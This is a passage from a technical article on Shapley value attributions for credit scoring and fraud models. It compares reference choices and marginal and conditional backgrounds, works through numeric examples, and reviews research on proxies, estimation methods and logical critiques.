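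The simulated lender accepted applications with a default probability of 0.25 or below. Nair and colleagues built the reference record by taking the 75th percentile of each predictor separately. The record had a long credit history, no overdue accounts and no recent inquiries, and its default probability was 0.016. They explained two refusals, with default probabilities of 0.294 and 0.858. The gaps to the reference were 3.24 and 5.91 in log-odds. The table shows each predictor's share of the gap, and each group's share when its predictors count as one player.

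| Predictors | Refusal at 0.294, separately | As a group | Refusal at 0.858, separately | As a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 59.5% | 59.4% | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Inquiries: 12 months; 24 months | 31.2%; 5.7% | 36.2% | 0%; 0% | 0% |
| Past due: accounts 30 days; accounts 60 days; amount | 0%; 0%; 0% | 0% | 31.3%; 16.6%; 28.9% | 75.7% |
| Balances: cards; total | 3.5%; −0.2% | 3.9% | 0.5%; −3.4% | −5.5% |
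| Utilisation: all accounts; cards | 0.0%; 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.0%; −0.4% | −0.3% |

All three past-due predictors get zero for the applicant at 0.294 because neither that applicant nor the reference had overdue accounts. In the other refusal, the same predictors make up about three quarters of the gap. Negative shares appear only among balances and utilisation, for which Nair and colleagues did not require the network's response to be monotonic.

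They grouped the predictors because several were highly correlated, which can put a hybrid record outside the range of the data, where the model is unreliable. Grouping hardly changes the explanation at 0.294, but at 0.858 it raises credit age's share from 26.5% to 30.2%, even though credit age is a group of its own. A feature's attribution can therefore depend on how the lender groups the other features.

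Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. Their arithmetic works with any reference point, as they say, but their example shows how much the choice matters. To be accepted, the applicant at 0.294 needed to lower their log-odds by 0.22, whereas the explanation divides up a gap of 3.24. About 93% of that gap is the distance between a borderline acceptance and a very safe borrower. A reference closer to the cutoff could produce a different order of reasons. They mention the nearest acceptable record as one option, but warn that it changes from applicant to applicant and may be hard to explain to several customers.

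Nair and colleagues also object to models whose scores change in steps, such as single decision trees and scorecards that sort values into bins. If a refused and an accepted applicant lie on either side of a step, the score gap to be explained stays the same size however similar the two become, and Nair and colleagues see no way to justify that to an applicant. The steps may be small in boosted models with many trees, so the objection to those models is mostly one of principle.

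### Points below maximum

The credit industry has long made the same kind of comparison, using a best-case reference. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax, describes "points below maximum" as an industry standard for producing reason codes, the short reasons that accompany a score. Higher consumer credit scores are better, unlike risk scores. For a logistic regression, the method subtracts the consumer's value for each feature from the value that earns the most points, multiplies the difference by the feature's weight and ranks the results. These are the fixed-baseline Shapley values of an additive model, with the best value of every feature as the reference. Shapley values extend the calculation to models with interactions.

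McBurnett and colleagues illustrate the choice of reference with a consumer who scores 600 on a scale from 300 to 850. Against an average score of 675, the attributions add up to −75, and some may be positive. Against the maximum of 850, they add up to −250, and in a monotone model none of them is positive. They prefer the maximum because they think a comparison with the average explains the score but not the refusal. Their argument is only half convincing because a lender's cutoff is normally well below 850, so most of the 250 points may have nothing to do with the refusal. They also insist that an explanation should use no other consumer's data, which rules out a population average but not necessarily a record of best possible values.

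The method depends on the reference having the best score. McBurnett and colleagues trained a monotone neural network and an unconstrained XGBoost model on 45,000 customers of a European lender. They built the reference record by setting each feature to the end of its range that should be safest. The record scored 941 in the network and 964 in the XGBoost model, but XGBoost scored some customers above 964. For one of them, the ratio of loan payments to income had the largest positive attribution, so a heavier burden had raised the score. An explanation built on this model could encourage people to borrow more. The monotone network is Equifax's own product, NeuroDecision, and a fairer test would have used an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints, which the software supports. Still, the two models predicted almost equally well, with Gini coefficients of 0.421 and 0.424, so the test shows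 that models with similar accuracy can have very different explanations.

With a best-case reference, even people who have no trouble getting credit receive reasons. VantageScore's *Did You Know* says that the company's models return reason codes for every score below a perfect one, even 825. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, a consumer page from the scoring company FICO, says that people with scores in the high 700s or 800s are sometimes surprised to receive them. In the two-feature credit model, an applicant with high utilisation and no missed payment scores 10% and is accepted, but the comparison with the best record assigns 6 points to utilisation.

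## Averaging over a population: marginal, joint-marginal and uniform backgrounds

A lender that doesn't want to defend a single reference record can compare the applicant with many records and average the results. The marginal, joint-marginal and uniform definitions all do this, and they differ only in how much weight each possible reference gets. Marginal references are real rows of a population, such as last year's applicants. Joint-marginal references mix values from different people, such as one person's income and another's account age. Uniform references don't depend on the population, and every allowed value of a feature is equally likely.

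### Averages of single comparisons

Let v_r(S) be the fixed-baseline value function for a reference record r. In all three definitions, the chance p(r) of drawing r does not depend on which features are known. The value function is therefore the same weighted average for every S:

$$v(S)=\sum_r p(r)\,v_r(S)$$

Shapley values are linear, so the attributions are averages with the same weights, as Merrick and Taly proved:

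$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_r p(r)\,\phi_i(v_r)$$

A feature the model does not use gets an attribution of zero against every reference, so its average attribution is also zero. The conditional definition does not guarantee this.

In the two-feature credit model, there are only four possible references for the refused applicant, who has high utilisation and a missed payment:

| Reference | High utilisation | Missed payment | Marginal weight | Joint-marginal weight | Uniform weight |
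|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 13 points | 23 points | 60% | 48.75% | 25% |
| High utilisation only | 0 | 30 points | 15% | 26.25% | 25% |
| Missed payment only | 20 points | 0 | 5% | 16.25% | 25% |
| Both marks | 0 | 0 | 20% | 8.75% | 25% |

The marginal attribution of high utilisation is 0.60 × 13 + 0.05 × 20 = 8.8 points, and that of the missed payment is 0.60 × 23 + 0.15 × 30 = 18.3 points. The other two backgrounds use the same comparisons with different weights:

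| Background | Average score | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 12.9% | 8.8 points | 18.3 points |
| Joint-marginal | 11.3% | 9.6 points | 19.1 points |
| Uniform | 18.5% | 8.25 points | 13.25 points |

The uniform background gives the missed payment the smallest attribution because half of its reference points also have a missed payment, compared with a quarter of real applicants.

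Marginal and joint-marginal attributions always agree when the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Switching one feature from the reference's value to the applicant's then changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, so the average depends only on that feature's distribution, which is the same in both backgrounds. For a linear model, the attribution is the feature's weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the mean, a formula that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives for SHAP values. In log-odds, both backgrounds therefore give the same attributions as the mean record, 0.64 for high utilisation and 1.34 for the missed payment. The uniform background gives 0.49 and 0.90 because it assumes that half of applicants have each mark.

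On the probability scale, the two marks interact. Alone they raise the score by 6 and 16 points, and together by 36, so the combination adds 14 points. The average score therefore depends on how often the marks occur together, which is 20% of the time in the population and 8.75% when they are drawn separately. Multiplying this difference of 11.25 percentage points by 14 points gives the 1.6-point gap between the two average scores. The two features share the gap equally, so each gains 0.8 points. The joint-marginal starting score of 11.3% is not the average score of any group the lender has dealt with.

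### Common values and rare ones

A feature value that most of the population shares gets a small attribution, even if the model relies on it heavily. Merrick and Taly show this with a second version of the moving-company model, which recommends only men who lift well. The applicant is again a man who lifts well, and the model gives him a score of 1.

| Background | Average score | Sex | Lifting |
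|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model's output depends equally on both features, but only the uniform background gives them equal attributions. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and 50% lift well, so being a man does little to set this applicant apart. Merrick and Taly regard the unequal shares as an artefact of the data. The unequal shares reasonably describe how this applicant differs from the others, but a value of 0.05 for sex would badly mislead an auditor checking for sex discrimination.

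The way a firm codes its data can also affect how common a value is. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a person aged 30 in data where that age is unusually low, so age appears very important. If the firm records ages in ranges, the same person may share a group such as "under 50" with most other people, and age appears less important.

Uniform backgrounds avoid this dependence on the population, but they create a worse problem when most people share one value of a feature and the rest are spread over a long range. The low-scoring person in Merrick and Taly's income model had no capital gains, and that feature received −0.03 against the marginal background. Against a uniform background it received −0.79, nearly the whole explanation, although more than 90% of people in the data have no capital gains either. A capital gain drawn uniformly from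 the range is almost never zero, so nearly all the imaginary people used for comparison had capital gains. Their average score was 0.82, while the real average was 0.24.

For the refused Lending Club borrower, the uniform background reduces the attribution of recently opened accounts from 0.10 to 0.03, below the address (0.07) and the credit score (0.05). The allowed range is also partly arbitrary, because one applicant with a very high income can widen it for everyone. A uniform background therefore suits yes-or-no features and small textbook models better than real credit data.

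### When positive and negative attributions cancel

Attributions of opposite sign can cancel in a credit model, as they did for the hour of day in the bicycle model. Suppose each rise of ten percentage points in an applicant's debt-to-income ratio adds 2 points to the risk score. An applicant with a ratio of 30% gets an attribution of +4 points against a reference at 10% and −4 points against a reference at 50%. If half the population is at 10% and half at 50%, the average attribution is zero. This is correct as an explanation of why the applicant's score differs from the population average, but a validator would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores debt.

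The cancelled amounts can be large. The bicycle model forecast 210 rentals for the hour in question. The hour of day received +140 against a group that made up 28% of the references and averaged 28 rentals, and −247 against another group that made up 10.5% and averaged 375.

### Which population

The average applicant depends on the population used as the background. A lender knows the outcome only for the loans it granted, so its training data usually consist of booked accounts. In the credit model, with its cutoff of 15%, the average score is 12.9% for all applicants but 5.2% for booked customers. Using booked customers as the background makes a missed payment contribute more to the refused applicant's score, because no booked customer has missed one.

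*RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full data set makes a negligible difference if the two have the same distribution. Credit data often fail this condition because the lender's earlier decisions selected the booked accounts. Using more rows does not help because, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out, changing the background data changes the distribution that the software approximates.

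A narrower population can make an explanation more useful. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains the predicted fifteen-year mortality of a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex contributed most. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer contributed, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. The paper recommends grouping references by meaningful features that people cannot change, such as age and sex. Grouping by age would hide any effect of age from a validator, as would using a single reference of the applicant's own age.

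Fraud teams face a similar choice between all transactions and the alert queue as the background. If they use the queue, the warning signs that most alerts share get attributions close to zero.

### How much fraud the background contains

Fraud is rare, so data scientists often discard most legitimate transactions to get a more balanced sample. Using that sample as the background changes the explanations. Suppose 1% of transactions are fraudulent. A new device appears in 90% of frauds and 5% of legitimate transactions, and an unusual amount appears in 30% of frauds and 1% of legitimate transactions. Within each class, the two signs are independent. A logistic regression that fits these frequencies exactly has an intercept of −7.19 in log-odds and adds 5.14 for a new device and 3.75 for an unusual amount. A transaction with both signs scores 1.70, which corresponds to a fraud probability of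 about 85%.

| Fraud in the background | Starting log-odds | New device | Unusual amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (original) | −6.84 | 4.84 | 3.70 |
| 10% | −6.35 | 4.45 | 3.60 |
| 50% (balanced) | −4.17 | 2.70 | 3.17 |

The model and the transaction are the same in every row. With the original background, the new device is the leading reason. In the balanced sample, nearly half of the references also have a new device, and the unusual amount ranks above it. The order changes when fraud makes up about 36% of the background. On the probability scale, the average starting score rises from 1% to 15%. It stays below 50% because the model still estimates the risk in the original population. By the averaging result, each attribution is a weighted average of the attributions against frauds alone and against legitimate transactions alone (0.51 and 4.88 for the new device), so it changes linearly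 with the share of fraud.

Balancing the training data raises the model's log-odds, which a firm can correct afterwards by subtracting a constant. Subtracting a constant does not change the log-odds attributions, so a firm can train on a balanced sample and still explain scores against the original mix of transactions.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) recommend balanced backgrounds in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*. They trained a neural network to predict death from the records of 44,918 intensive-care patients, of whom 8.8% died, and computed SHAP values against two backgrounds, one with 8.8% deaths and one with 50%. Balancing reordered the features in the middle of the importance ranking, raising heart rate and lactate and lowering creatinine and temperature, but the most and least important features mostly kept their places. It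 also removed 11 of 14 outliers, which were patients whose attribution for some feature broke the general pattern, such as when old age appeared to reduce the risk of death.

They then trained new models on only the top-ranked features. When they balanced both the background and the patients being explained, the top three features gave an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.733 under the original ranking. The difference was 0.003 with the top ten features and negligible with the top fifteen.

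This evidence for balancing is modest because it comes from one network and one hospital data set, and a ranking that helps to select features does not necessarily explain a single case better. Liu and colleagues say that an unbalanced background probably overestimates the attributions of the rare class, which assumes that there is a correct starting score other than the population average. A fraud team that wants to know why a transaction stands out from ordinary traffic should keep the original mix. If the team instead wants to compare the transaction with a balanced mix of frauds and legitimate payments, it could balance the background and report this.

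### Records no applicant could have

Because the missing features are drawn independently of the known ones, the calculation may combine values that never occur together, which is called an off-distribution record. The training data contained no such records, but the model's scores for them still enter the explanation.

Suppose a credit model uses two features that cannot both be true of the same applicant. One is whether the applicant is new to credit, meaning they opened their first account in the past three years. The other is whether they have had a mortgage for more than ten years.

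| New to credit | Long-standing mortgage | Share of applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 50% | 4% |
| No | No | 30% | 12% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 20% |

Two decision trees fit this table perfectly. One splits first on the mortgage and assigns 4% to everyone with a long-standing one. The other splits first on whether the applicant is new to credit and assigns 20% to everyone who is. The trees differ only on the impossible applicant, someone new to credit with a long-standing mortgage, who scores 4% in the first tree and 20% in the second.

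Suppose an applicant who is new to credit scores 20%. When only the fact that they are new to credit is known, the marginal method draws the mortgage field from the population, so half of the draws produce an impossible applicant who is new to credit but has a long-standing mortgage. With the first tree, being new to credit gets 4.4 points and the lack of a long-standing mortgage gets 6.0. With the second tree, they get 8.4 and 2.0. Both explanations start from the same average of 9.6%, but they give different leading reasons for the same score.

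Joint-marginal and uniform backgrounds give such records even more weight. When no features are known, the marginal method uses only real applicants, while the joint-marginal method gives the impossible applicant a weight of 10% and the uniform method gives it 25%.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, written at the US bank Capital One, derives a similar result for a model with one numerical feature and a flag for whether it is positive. A regression formula and a decision tree can agree wherever data exist and still divide the score differently between the two features. A tree that never uses the flag gives it zero. Rozenfeld also studied French motor insurance, in which safe drivers earn a lower score over the years. Drivers aged 18 to 23 rarely have the best score of 50, but a marginal background often combines their age with it. Rozenfeld instead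 compares each driver only with drivers of the same age. On 3,150 test cases, this changed the attributions of the safety score considerably, while those of most other features hardly moved. But the starting value then varies with age, and age gets no attribution without added causal assumptions.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, show that this instability is general. Models with almost identical predictions on the data can have very different marginal attributions. Working at the card issuer Discover, they point out that this matters to firms that retrain their models periodically, because the reasons they give for refusals could change even when scores barely do. They propose grouping dependent features. In the mortgage example, treating the two features as one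 player gives the pair 10.4 points with either tree, because the calculation never uses the impossible applicant. If the groups are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional values of each whole group are equal.

Off-distribution records are also a weakness in audits, because a dishonest firm can make explanations that rest on them look harmless.

### The case against expected scores

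Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva reject expected scores altogether as a basis for explanation and use logical definitions instead. A set of features is sufficient if their values in the explained record guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they showed that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has zero.

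Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four yes-or-no features, all zero in the explained record, and a predicted output of 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee the output, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, while the others have −0.120 each. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger value than a relevant one for at least one record, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest value for at least one record. Across the roughly one million combinations of function and record, the rates were about 10% and 0.16%.

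Averaging over references can give a relevant feature a Shapley value of zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model that returns 1 whenever its first input is 1. If the first input is 0, the model returns −0.5 when the second input is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. For the record (1,1), the first input guarantees the output of 1, yet over evenly weighted records it gets 0 and the second input gets 0.25. The first input gets 0 because its values of +0.5 against the reference (0,0) and −0.5 against (0,1) cancel. They also construct a continuous model with the same defect, to answer the objection that such examples depend on discontinuous outputs.

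They propose a different value function, equal to 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their example, it gives the first input 1 and the second 0. In the two-feature credit model, it attributes the refusal entirely to the missed payment, which is enough to guarantee refusal. If the lender instead asks about the exact score of 40%, which requires both marks, each mark gets one half. These attributions no longer show the marks' effects on the score, which were 13 and 23 points.

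One reply is that relevance and attribution measure different things, so a disagreement between them does not prove either wrong. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had justified Shapley values by promising zero to any feature without influence. But their promise covers only features that add nothing to any group of features. In the two-input example, learning the second input raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, so that input does not qualify. The axioms therefore hold, and the dispute is over what "influence" should mean. The logical meaning has some appeal for a refused applicant, because the marginal explanation gives high utilisation 8.8 points although the lender would have refused the applicant without it.

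In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) accept part of the defence, since they blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. Their examples assume independent, uniformly distributed features, for which the marginal, joint-marginal, uniform and conditional definitions all give the same scores. Switching between these definitions therefore does not answer the criticism.

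*Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no efficient method can give zero to exactly the irrelevant features unless P = NP. For complex models, the tool from Létoffé and colleagues avoids this problem by testing the guarantee only on a sample of records, which weakens it. They report essentially no correlation between the tool's rankings and SHAP's in tests on eleven data sets, but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap in top features, where 1 means identical, was below 0.45 on eight data sets but 0.70 and 0.84 on two of the others.

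## Conditioning on what is known about the applicant

A lender can keep impossible applicants out of the calculation by filling in the absent features only from people who share the applicant's known values. For someone known to be new to credit, the mortgage field then comes from other applicants who are new to credit, and none of them has a long-standing mortgage. This rule defines conditional Shapley values:

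$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here v(S) is the average score of the applicants who match the record being explained on every feature in S. If the features are independent, matching on S does not change the distribution of the other features, so the conditional and marginal definitions give the same attributions.

In the two-feature credit model, the average score is 27.1% among applicants with high utilisation and 36% among those who have missed a payment. The refused applicant has both marks and scores 40%, so

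$$\phi_U = \tfrac12(27.1-12.9)+\tfrac12(40-36) = 9.1$$

$$\phi_D = \tfrac12(36-12.9)+\tfrac12(40-27.1) = 18.0$$

The marginal attributions were 8.8 and 18.3 points, which is almost the same split. That closeness is an accident of this record. Matching raises v(U) by 9.6 points and v(D) by 9.0, and the split depends only on the difference between the two. The definitions disagree much more about an accepted applicant who has high utilisation but has never missed a payment:

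| Applicant | Score | Definition | High utilisation | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both marks | 40% | Marginal | 8.8 points | 18.3 points |
| Both marks | 40% | Conditional | 9.1 points | 18.0 points |
| High utilisation only | 10% | Marginal | 4.25 points | −7.15 points |
| High utilisation only | 10% | Conditional | 9.5 points | −12.4 points |

Most people with high utilisation have missed a payment, so under the conditional definition, learning that the applicant has high utilisation raises the expected score a lot. Learning that their payment record is clean then lowers it again. The choice of definition matters most for applicants who, like this one, break the usual pattern.

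### When the model ignores a feature

Suppose the lender switches to a simpler model that uses only the payment record and gives a score of 30% to applicants who have missed a payment and 5% to everyone else. The average score is 11.25%. For the applicant with both a missed payment and high utilisation, the marginal definition attributes the entire 18.75-point difference from the average to the missed payment and none of it to utilisation.

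The conditional definition gives utilisation 4.0 points and the missed payment 14.7, even though the model's formula does not contain utilisation. Of the applicants with high utilisation, 57% have missed a payment, so their average score under the new model is 19.3%. Learning only that utilisation is high therefore raises the expected score from 11.25% to 19.3%, and the definition attributes half of that increase to utilisation.

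An unused feature can receive as large a share as the feature the model uses, as lifting did in the moving-company example. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the general formula for a linear model with two standardised features. If the model uses only the second feature, with weight β, and the features have correlation ρ, the first feature receives ρβx₁/2.

Conditional attributions also depend on which unused columns the analyst includes as players. In the example above, the payment record would get all 18.75 points if it were the only player, but it gets 14.7 when utilisation is added. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, saw the same effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added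 body mass index to the explanation, though not to the model, it received credit and the other features received less. A lender with hundreds of unused columns in its data warehouse would have to justify which ones it included. Marginal attributions do not change when the analyst adds unused columns.

### Proxies for protected characteristics

Lenders usually leave characteristics such as race and sex out of their models, but other variables can carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on proxies in lending, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. It notes that training a model on them can arguably amount to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables for this reason.

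Suppose that, in the payment-only model, U stands for membership of a protected group instead of high utilisation, with the same frequencies. The model never receives this information, but members of the group have an average score of 19.3%, against 6.9% for everyone else. The marginal definition gives membership zero, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that scores do not differ by group. The conditional definition gives it 4.0 points, which could lead the auditor to conclude, also wrongly, that the model contains the characteristic. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of this second mistake, because a firm that has removed a feature for fairness could appear to be using it. An auditor also cannot tell from the 4.0 points whether missed payments are a fair predictor of default that happens to be unevenly distributed or a stand-in for the group.

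Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider a marginal value of zero for an unused feature more dangerous than a nonzero conditional value. If the other columns determine a person's sex, a modeller can replace sex in the formula with those columns, and the new model will score everyone exactly as before without using sex. They tested an approximate version on census data by training a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then training it further with a penalty on dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal importance for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but the conditional values for the two networks were similar.

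A marginal audit can therefore miss a great deal. But a conditional audit depends only on the scores that real people receive, so it cannot distinguish a lender that uses sex from one that has removed it and reaches the same scores using other variables. If the law treats those two lenders differently, the auditor also needs the marginal result.

Even if a protected feature's Shapley value is zero under both definitions, this does not prove that scores are independent of the protected characteristic, a condition called demographic parity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proves that for a linear model with independent features, zero Shapley values for the protected feature are an exact test of demographic parity. For dependent features, it gives a counterexample in which the protected feature is the square of another feature. The model uses only that other feature,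 so the marginal value of the protected feature is zero. If the other feature is symmetric around zero, the conditional value is also zero, because the square does not reveal the sign and so does not change the expected score. People with large squares still have scores far from the average, both high and low, so more of them will fall on the wrong side of a strict cutoff.

The results of such audits also depend on the random seed used in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers a proxy that is strongly correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance. Two auditors who train the same type of model on the same data with different seeds may reach opposite conclusions about whether it relies on the proxy. The paper recommends training many models and combining their attributions. Conditional values should vary less between retrained models that give real applicants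 nearly the same scores, but they are subject to errors in estimating the conditional averages.

### Why exact matching fails

The credit example has only four kinds of applicant, so it is easy to find others who match on any feature. Real records rarely match. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* that a bank is unlikely to have a single customer with a credit score of 3.879 and an income of exactly $112,643. Yes-or-no features are easier to match when there are few of them, but 20 allow more than a million combinations.

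Sundararajan and Najmi show that when every value in the explained record is unique, all features receive the same attribution, whatever the model does. Once any feature is known, the only matching record is the applicant's own, so v jumps from the average to the applicant's score. The first feature in each order therefore gets the whole difference, and each feature comes first equally often. With ten such features, a refused applicant at 40%, 27 points above the average, would get 2.7 points for each.

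They also tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional definition still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten attributions equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the credit given to an unused feature is entirely an error. The model's output is ten times the second of two independent features, and one outlier among 100 records has the values 5 and 1. Exact matching gives the first feature 5 of the outlier's 10 points, although that feature has no connection with the score, directly or through the second feature. When a proxy audit finds credit for an unused column, it is therefore worth checking how many records the estimate is based on.

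One remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi counted records as matching if each known feature was within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the applicant's value, and the two tolerances gave different attributions. A narrow tolerance leaves too few records to average, while a wide one includes people who do not resemble the applicant. With no limit, the method becomes the marginal one. Zhao and colleagues show that the same trade-off affects every way of estimating conditional averages, because each either relies on sparse data or assumes something about the population that may be false.

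### Ways to estimate the conditional average

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into six classes. One assumes the features are independent, which gives marginal values. Three others draw plausible values for the absent features and average the model's scores over the draws.

Parametric methods assume a form for the joint distribution of the features. The Gaussian method fits a mean for each feature and the correlations between them, and standard formulas then give the distribution of the absent features. For example, if income and credit limit have a correlation of 0.6, an applicant whose income is one standard deviation above average has an expected limit 0.6 standard deviations above average, and the standard deviation of the limit falls to 0.8 of its original value. The copula method uses ranks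 to convert each feature to a normal scale, then converts the sampled values back. It handles skewed features such as balances better, but the Gaussian version still assumes that features depend on each other as they would in a normal distribution.

The empirical method is a form of nearest neighbours that uses real records. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) extended KernelSHAP to use this method. Training records get more weight the closer they are to the applicant on the known features, with a distance that accounts for the features' scales and correlations.

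Generative methods learn the conditional distribution without assuming its form. A conditional inference tree splits the training records on the known features and draws the unknown ones from the records in the applicant's leaf. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, can learn to fill in any set of missing features from the rest.

The two remaining classes use regression instead of draws. Both train models to predict the risk model's score from the known features alone. The prediction that minimises squared error is the conditional average, so a well-trained regression estimates v(S) directly. Separate regression trains one model for each subset of features except the empty and full sets, which means 16,382 models for 14 features. Surrogate regression trains a single model on records in which some features are hidden.

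Olsen and colleagues compared the classes of methods on simulated and real data. Parametric methods were the most accurate when the assumed distribution was nearly right. For data of unknown form, which includes most credit files, they recommend a generative method or a regression model of the same type as the risk model. A lender with a boosted-tree risk model would therefore use boosted trees for the regressions too. Regression takes a long time to train but then explains new records quickly, while sampling methods need little preparation but take longer for each record. A lender that must explain thousands of refusals from a model that rarely changes would probably prefer regression.

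Neural networks used to be too slow to train separately for every subset. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid the training by using TabPFN, a network that has already learned from more than 100 million synthetic tables. It reads a new table as context and makes predictions at once. In their main simulation, with eight features, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, although parametric methods still did better when the data really were Gaussian. They then used five real data sets, three of which appear here:

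| Method | Abalone (8 features) | Wine (11 features) | Census income (14 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 9.144 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.180 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.259 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.213 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Separate TabPFN (version 2) | 1.145 | 0.144 | 0.029 |

The figures are average squared differences between the model's prediction for a record and the estimated v(S), so lower is better. Even the true conditional average would not score zero, because the known features never completely determine the prediction, so only differences within a column are meaningful. In the abalone data, where the shellfish's measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, ignoring dependence produces much larger errors. In the census data, the numerical features are almost uncorrelated, and accounting for dependence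 helps less.

TabPFN did best where the model being explained was smooth. The wine model was a random forest and the census model a boosted one, and the tree-based regressions did better on both. Olsen and Christensen call TabPFN slightly worse on these two data sets, which is fair for the census data but understates the gap on the wine data, where version 2 barely improved on marginal draws and the best variant reached only 0.129. Most credit and fraud models are made of trees, so the results on these two data sets are the more relevant ones. TabPFN's advantage there is speed. On the census data it needed about three days on a graphics processor, against 35 days for the tree-based alternative on an ordinary processor, and a lighter version that scored almost as well took about 11 hours. These times are for explaining 162 people over all subsets of features, so a lender would have to sample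 the subsets.

Most of these methods return a single figure without a margin of error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives confidence intervals for conditional importance. In simulations with 500 records, its 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. The simulated data were Gaussian, as the method assumed, so real credit data would be a harder test. The intervals apply to a feature's importance across the whole population, so they would not show how certain the reasons for one applicant's refusal are.

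### The causal defence of marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional average and used the marginal average as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that approximating the conditional average more closely would make the explanations worse. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that enter the program. A person's income may affect their utilisation, or a third factor may affect both, but inside the program the only causal links run from the inputs to the output. To find the effect of one input, one therefore sets it to a chosen value and leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution. The resulting average is the marginal v(S), and calculating it requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another outside the program.

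This argument is hard to fault as long as the question is what a program does with its inputs. But a refused applicant can change the utilisation field only by changing a balance or a limit, so an explanation about inputs alone does not show what would happen if the applicant paid off a card.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional definition fundamentally flawed. With two features, conditional attributions are the average of the attributions under two causal assumptions, that the first feature drives the second and that the second drives the first. For the refused applicant, if missed payments drive utilisation, the missed payment gets 23.1 points and utilisation 4. If utilisation drives missed payments, the missed payment gets 12.9 points and utilisation 14.2. The conditional attributions are the averages, 18.0 for the missed payment and 9.1 for utilisation. Rozenfeld concludes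 that the definition produces spurious causal effects in both directions from a mere correlation.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion needs an extra premise. With two players, any Shapley value is an average over two orders, and each order can be read either as a causal story or as the order in which somebody learns two facts. A person who learns that utilisation is high has good reason to expect a higher score, without making any claim about causes. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly notes that most attributions describe associations and become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. The objection does hold against presenting conditional attributions as effects, and people who receive reasons for a refusal will probably read them as effects.

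Conditional attributions also pose a more practical problem for lenders, who often require that a model's predicted risk never fall when a warning sign gets worse. The attribution for that sign can fall even when the predicted risk rises. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model gives 100 points for one mark and 1 point for another, and three kinds of record are equally common: both marks, only the 100-point mark, and only the 1-point mark. The 1-point feature's attribution is +16.1 for the record with only the 100-point mark and −7.9 for the record with both. Having the 1-point mark raises the score but lowers the feature's attribution, because the records with that mark include the only group with a very low score. Marginal attributions cannot do this, because each is an average of comparisons in which a worse warning sign never lowers the score.

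### Scores where the model had no data

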